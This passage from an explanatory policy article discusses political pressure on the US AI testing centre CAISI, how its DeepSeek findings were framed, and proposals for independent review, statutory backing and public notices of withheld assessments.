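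Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political officials could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press story doesn't establish that anyone has altered a result.

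The 2025 announcement on DeepSeek shows how politics can affect the way a test is presented without changing the numbers. Commerce Secretary Lutnick credited the president's AI Action Plan for the report and said that DeepSeek's weakness showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered three models from one Chinese company, so they couldn't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

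The announcement also states that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. The evidence was that one of the four American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. This is useful to a buyer, but the heading makes it sound like a finding about American models as a group.

CAISI's later findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro's costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking largely favoured the Chinese companies, which is some evidence against systematic bias in the results it published. But these findings can't show whether CAISI withheld other results for political reasons.

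### Proposals for more independent assessments

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres to check the classified standard. These nonprofit centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. They already have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

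An outside check of this kind could catch technical errors, but it would take extra time and money. It would be less effective against political pressure, because the research centres depend on the government for their funding. The public also wouldn't learn anything from it unless somebody published the conclusions.

The order lets "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, use the most advanced models early, but there are no public criteria for choosing them. The federation's other proposal is for NIST to publish some. A company could then see why it had been left out, even if the models' test results remained secret.

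Several proposals in Congress would strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre and have it license private organisations to audit AI developers. Developers wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

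A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to close or sideline the centre, but it wouldn't necessarily produce more public evidence, because an agency with a secure budget can still publish nothing. A stronger rule could follow the US law on weapons testing, which has long required the Pentagon's test office to report to Congress every year and to provide an unclassified version of any classified report.

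An AI testing agency could publish a short notice for each assessment it withholds, giving the model and version, the subject and date of the tests, the reason for withholding the results and a date for reviewing that decision. If even the model's name is too sensitive to publish, the agency could still report how many assessments it has withheld and why, so that readers don't mistake an unpublished test for one that never took place.
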